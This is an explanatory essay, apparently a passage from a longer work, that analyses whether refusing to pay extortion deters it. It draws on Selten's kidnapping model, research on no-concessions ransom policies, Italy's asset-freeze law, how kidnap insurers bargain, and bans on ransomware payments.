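Suppose the buyer of the metal parts can't tell whether the supplier's costs have risen. He thinks there is a 60% chance that they have, in which case she will stop if he refuses to pay more. If they haven't, she will deliver at the old price even if he refuses. Paying $12.50 a part costs him an extra $2,500. Refusing costs him an extra $6,000 if she stops, or $3,600 on average, so he should pay. But if paying would create an even chance that another supplier will make a false claim and get $2,500 from him, the average cost of paying rises to $3,750, and he should refuse.

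He would do better than either by checking whether her costs have risen. Suppose an accountant charges him $200 to examine her invoices. If her costs have risen, he pays the extra $2,500, and if they haven't, he refuses. His average extra cost is 0.6 × 2,500 + 200, or $1,700. Other suppliers also learn that he pays for higher costs only when they can prove them. But he will sometimes refuse a truthful supplier who has no proof, and lose his parts.

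The farmers can't verify which kind of bandits they are facing, but they may not have to. Suppose one murderous band and nine weaker ones would come over the next ten years if the farmers were known to pay. Paying them all would cost 500 sacks. Refusing them all would deter the weaker bands but cost 1,100 sacks when the murderous one attacked. For 200 sacks, the farmers could build a wall that adds 50 sacks' worth of injuries to the cost of any attack. The murderous band would then lose 10 sacks by attacking instead of gaining 40, so the farmers could safely refuse every band.

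## Evidence from ransom and ransomware policies

Refusing to pay protects a target only if extorters learn of the refusal and stay away, whereas the farmers' wall kept them safe whatever the bandits had heard about them. Since the 1970s, some governments have refused to pay kidnappers, partly in the hope of deterring them.

### What a ban would do in Selten's model

*A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) describes a game between a kidnapper and a hostage's family. The kidnapper decides whether to take a hostage and, if he does, demands a ransom. The family offers some or all of it, and the kidnapper then either releases the hostage for that amount or kills the hostage. *Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's solution and extends it.

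Killing never benefits the kidnapper, so by backward induction the family could offer nothing and still get the hostage back. Selten avoids this result by supposing that a low offer may provoke the kidnapper to kill irrationally:

chance of killing = *a* × (1 − offer ÷ demand)

The constant *a* lies between 0 and 1. A family that pays in full runs no risk, and one that offers nothing runs a risk of *a*.

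Suppose *a* is one in four and the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $1 million (*W*). The police have a 20% chance of catching the kidnapper (*q*), whether or not he kills the hostage. If they catch him after he releases the hostage, they return the ransom to the family and he suffers a loss equivalent to $500,000 (*X*). Selten's solution gives two amounts.

- The largest demand the family will meet in full is *aW* ÷ ((1 + *a*)(1 − *q*)), or $250,000.
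- The kidnapper's average gain from making that demand is *aW* ÷ (1 + *a*) − *qX*, or $100,000.

The kidnapper asks for $250,000, because the family would respond to a higher demand by offering less. If the police raise their chance of catching him to 30%, the ransom rises to about $286,000, because the family is more likely to get its money back. His average gain still falls to $50,000, and to nothing at 40%.

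Selten's model doesn't include a ban on payment, but its equations show what would happen if everyone obeyed one. A kidnapper who could never collect a ransom would risk punishment for nothing, so he would take no hostages. But if he already held a hostage when the ban began, that hostage's chance of being killed would rise from zero to one in four. The family's average loss would rise only from $200,000 to $250,000, because paying the ransom was already nearly as bad for them as refusing.

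A ban on ransom payments may not deter kidnappers if some families break it. Suppose a kidnapper who gets no ransom loses $125,000 on average. Kidnapping is still profitable if more than about 56% of families pay in secret, and the families who obey the law then run the extra risk without deterring anyone.

In Iqbal and colleagues' model, the chance of capture depends on what the kidnapper does with the hostage. If the police are more likely to catch kidnappers who kill, releasing the hostage remains his best choice. If they are more likely to catch those who release their hostages, perhaps because the hostages can give evidence, he may do better to kill even after an offer of payment. Penalties can have a similar effect. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that hostage deaths became more common after Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because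 killing the hostage then added less to the kidnapper's punishment. The trend reversed once Italy also raised the penalty for killing a hostage.

### The estimated effect of concessions

*Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) provides the main evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping. It analyzes kidnappings by terrorists between 1978 and 2013 using a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model. Roughly, the model treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate, estimates how that rate responds to events such as earlier concessions, and detects any dates when the whole pattern shifted.

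*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) compares how often someone made a concession to free hostages from each of three groups of countries.

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Rest of the European Union | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

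The last two rows overlap because most of the ten countries belong to the European Union. Brandt and colleagues estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64–87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26–57% more over the whole period.

Sandler describes making concessions to kidnappers as trading one hostage for another, because each concession leads to about one more abduction (Horner 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, a university press release). His earlier paper with Brandt, *Hostage taking* (2009), found that past concessions did more to generate kidnappings than the other factors it examined. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini 2012) reports that Brandt and Sandler estimated a higher figure of two or three further abductions for each concession.

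Kidnappers won concessions in about one in ten American and British cases, and in fewer than one in four cases involving the ten countries that reportedly pay, so these figures don't compare countries that always refuse with countries that always pay. The claimed benefit for the United States and Britain is that they avoided additional kidnappings. Americans remained the most frequent victims, with 84 kidnapped after 2001, but Sandler claims that many more would have been kidnapped if the United States had paid.

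A group that is gaining territory may also win more negotiations and take more hostages because it is getting stronger, even if concessions don't lead to more kidnappings. A changepoint can capture a sudden change in strength, but a gradual one is harder to separate from the effect of paying.

If payment does cause more kidnappings, it may do so by teaching kidnappers to expect more money, as the argument for refusal assumes, or by funding more kidnappings. Jenkins notes that the Tupamaros, an urban guerrilla group in Uruguay, needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while Argentine guerrillas could get that much or more from one kidnapping. Refusing to pay denies kidnappers the money even if the refuser gains no reputation for refusing.

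### Why Jenkins is more doubtful

Jenkins, who has studied hostage-taking since the 1970s and advised on ransom negotiations, finds little evidence that the American policy deters kidnappers. In the Global Terrorism Database, he counted 356 kidnappings of Americans and 149 of British citizens between 1970 and 2016, compared with 143 of French citizens and 108 of Germans, even though the American and British governments had the clearest policies of refusal.

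That ranking can't settle the matter either. If kidnappers seize ten of the 100,000 Americans living in a dangerous region and six of the 20,000 French people there, more Americans become hostages, but each French person faces three times the risk. Jenkins accepts that Americans may top the list partly because so many are abroad. The numbers are also small, at about eight Americans a year, so a single event can distort them. In a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Turkey had the most hostages taken by jihadist groups, largely because two incidents involved 77 people.

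Jenkins's stronger argument is that many kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can, and that criminal gangs sometimes sell hostages to terrorists, who then decide what to do with them. Loertscher and Milton found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who became one. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages, likewise found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

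This may explain part of the disagreement with Brandt and colleagues. Loertscher and Milton allow that ransoms might encourage groups to kidnap more people without leading them to target particular nationalities. Suppose a gang takes ten foreigners a year without checking their passports. Nine come from countries that pay $1 million each, and one is American. If the United States paid the same, the gang's income would rise by only 11%. The American refusal therefore does little to discourage the gang. The little deterrence it provides protects foreigners of every nationality, but all the harm from the refusal falls on the American hostage.

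Even kidnappers who know their victim's nationality may not believe that the government will refuse their demands. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to get hostages released in Lebanon. As some hostages came home, kidnappers took others. Other governments have also made concessions to free Americans, and families and employers have paid privately, which the United States discourages but generally doesn't prevent. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 New York Times investigation that found European governments had helped al Qaeda and its affiliates collect at least $125 million while officially denying that they paid. When payments are secret, both researchers and kidnappers may mistake some payers for refusers.

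Finally, some kidnappers can get what they want even if no one meets their demands. They may take hostages for publicity, as shields against bombing, or to drive foreigners out. Some make demands they expect a government to reject so that they can blame it for the killing. The first premise of the argument for refusing extortion fails for these groups, because they don't need to expect payment to take hostages. The argument applies better to criminals who want cash, but many of them expect it from a family or company and have no reason to care about government policy.

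### Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina

In early research, Jenkins compared three South American countries that responded differently to urban guerrillas. Brazil released 15 prisoners in 1969 to free the American ambassador. The guerrillas then kidnapped the Japanese consul general and the German and Swiss ambassadors, and the government gave in each time, releasing 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused to release prisoners, but the Tupamaros kept kidnapping people, often for publicity.

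In Argentina the government also refused, so the guerrillas turned to companies. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. When companies sent their foreign executives home, kidnappers took local employees instead. The extortion had moved from a target that refused to another target, which is a poor result if the aim is to reduce extortion overall.

By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in all three countries, and Jenkins thinks this was mainly because governments had suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. The escalation in Brazil and Argentina still suggests that concessions encouraged the earlier kidnappings. But counting kidnappings up to the point when the groups had been destroyed would make Brazil's concessions look harmless and Uruguay's refusal look effective.

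Jenkins also points out that American families have usually paid ransoms to ordinary kidnappers inside the United States, yet kidnapping is uncommon there because the police usually catch the kidnappers. In Selten's model, this corresponds to a *q* high enough to make kidnapping unprofitable even though families are willing to pay.

### This hostage and the next

The evidence about hostages already taken is clearer. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America found that these groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, one in three from Britain and one in four from the United States. It also reports more hostage deaths after France began moving towards a policy of refusing to pay ransoms in 2010.

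Refusal may not account for the whole difference. Jihadists were at war with the United States and had other reasons to kill Americans. But suppose it does, so that refusing raises a hostage's risk of death from 12% to 47%. Suppose also that each concession leads to *x* further abductions on average, that governments pay for those hostages too, and that refusing leads to none. If *x* is below one, each original payment results in a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) hostages, including the first. The average number of deaths is then

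0.12 ÷ (1 − *x*)

This exceeds the 0.47 deaths from refusing when *x* is above about 0.74, or about three further abductions for every four concessions. Sandler's estimate of one further abduction per concession is above that threshold, and the earlier estimate of two or three is far above it. If Jenkins is right that most kidnappers ignore a government's policy, *x* may be close to zero, and refusal mostly adds deaths.

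The calculation leaves out what terrorists do with the money, and counting it would strengthen the case for refusal. It also combines studies that counted different kidnappings. It does show that the result depends heavily on *x*, which researchers can only estimate by comparing what happened with what they think would have happened otherwise. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* adds that many kidnappings go unreported, especially in armed conflicts, so even the count of kidnappings is incomplete.

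### Italy's ban

In March 1991 Italy passed a law that required the authorities to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's close family, which had previously been discretionary. The law also restricted insurance.

Kidnapping then almost disappeared, but Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, a study of the Calabrian mafia, show that most of the fall came earlier. Italy had 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, or 46 a year. In the next ten years it had 102, or about ten a year, and for most of that time the freeze was not yet compulsory. Other explanations include the growth of the drug trade, which offered the mafia more money for less risk. Barbieri and Mete treat both the law and the drug trade as parts of a broader explanation that includes changes in policing and pressure on politicians to protect victims.

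Families could also get round the law. Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they collected five billion lire, half their demand, despite the freeze. Jenkins says bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect.

Detotto and colleagues (2012) studied how long kidnappers in Sardinia held their victims between 1960 and 2010. They report that policies meant to stop families from paying ransoms led to significantly shorter kidnappings. Shorter kidnappings would benefit hostages, but the study covers only the 134 who survived and leaves out 28 who died. If a ban led kidnappers to kill some hostages they would otherwise have held for months, the average captivity among survivors would also get shorter.

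Vannini, Detotto and McCannon's *Ransom Kidnapping* (2015) concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but may affect how many hostages die and how long kidnappers hold the survivors. This fits Selten's model, although Italy is weak evidence that such limits reduce kidnapping, because so much else was changing there.

### How insurers bargain

Insurers have an interest in keeping ransoms low without losing the hostage. Jenkins once worked for a company that handled kidnapping cases for the insurer AIG. In the foreword to Jenkins's report, John Parachini of the research organisation RAND writes that by then each insurer in this business had its own team of specialist responders. The political economist Anja Shortland describes how such negotiators make kidnappers bargain hard for each increase in the offer, so that the kidnappers come to believe the money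 is running out.

The model in Detotto and colleagues' 2012 paper helps explain why this works. The family raises its offer every day, and the kidnapper waits until another day's increase is no longer worth the cost and the risk. Suppose the offer starts at $20,000, holding the hostage costs the kidnapper $1,000 a day, and each day he has a 2% chance of losing the whole ransom through an escape or a police raid.

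| Daily increase in the offer | Ransom he accepts | Days he waits |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $195,000 | 35 |
| $2,000 | $48,000 | 14 |

Raising the offer in smaller steps reduces both the ransom and the length of captivity, provided the kidnapper can predict the offers and doesn't kill the hostage out of frustration, which is the risk in Selten's model. Starting with a lower offer, however, makes the kidnapper wait longer to reach the same amount.

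Paying a low ransom still brings the hostage home and makes future kidnappings less attractive than paying a high one would, though refusing to pay would discourage them more. Insurance could make kidnapping more attractive if kidnappers learn who has it. *Kidnap Insurance and its Impact on Kidnapping Outcomes* presents a model in which families should insure fully if doing so doesn't make kidnapping more likely, and only partly if it does. Insurance also lets families buy back hostages from kidnappers who are more willing to kill, which may reduce deaths.

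### Ransomware

Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays for the key. We can adapt Selten's model by treating the files as the hostage and changing mainly two parameters. An attacker in another country may have almost no chance of being caught, so *q* is close to zero. A victim who offers nothing will almost certainly not get the key, so *a* is close to one. The victim will then pay at most about half of what losing the files would cost.

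A company that would lose $1 million without its files will therefore pay a demand of about $500,000. If an attack costs the attacker $60,000, he profits as long as more than 12% of such victims pay. A ban would deter him only if it pushed the share who pay below 12%, or below 1% if he can automate the attack and cut its cost to $5,000.

Good backups make the company safer whether or not the attacker knows its policy on paying. If they reduce the cost of losing the files to $100,000, the attacker can get at most about $50,000, which is less than the $60,000 the attack costs him. If he attacks anyway, the company loses a tenth as much by refusing to pay. Backups don't help if he has also copied the files and threatens to publish them. Paying may not help much either, since he can keep a copy and demand more money later, like the photographer with the compromising picture.

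Governments have mostly started by banning ransom payments by their own organisations. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 passed laws forbidding state agencies and local governments to pay. In July 2025 the British government said it intended to ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure.

The effect of a partial ban on ransom payments depends on whether attackers choose their victims, just as it depends on whether kidnappers choose theirs by nationality. Suppose a gang attacks at random, one victim in ten is a public body, and half of all victims pay. A ban that every public body obeys reduces the share who pay from 50% to 45%, which will hardly discourage the gang. Public bodies are attacked as often as before and can no longer pay to recover their data. If the gang chooses its victims, it has reason to avoid public bodies, but it may attack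 private companies instead. Counting only attacks on public bodies would then make the ban look successful even if the total number of attacks hadn't changed.

The share of victims who pay can mislead in a similar way. If 50 out of 100 victims pay one year and 60 out of 300 pay the next, the share falls from 50% to 20% while attackers collect more ransoms. Companies that sell recovery or negotiation services see only the victims who come to them, and they have a commercial interest in how serious the problem looks. A fair test of a ban would need the number of attempted attacks, before and after the law, on organisations it covers and on those it doesn't, along with what each victim lost. It would also need honest reports of payment from organisations for which paying had just become illegal.
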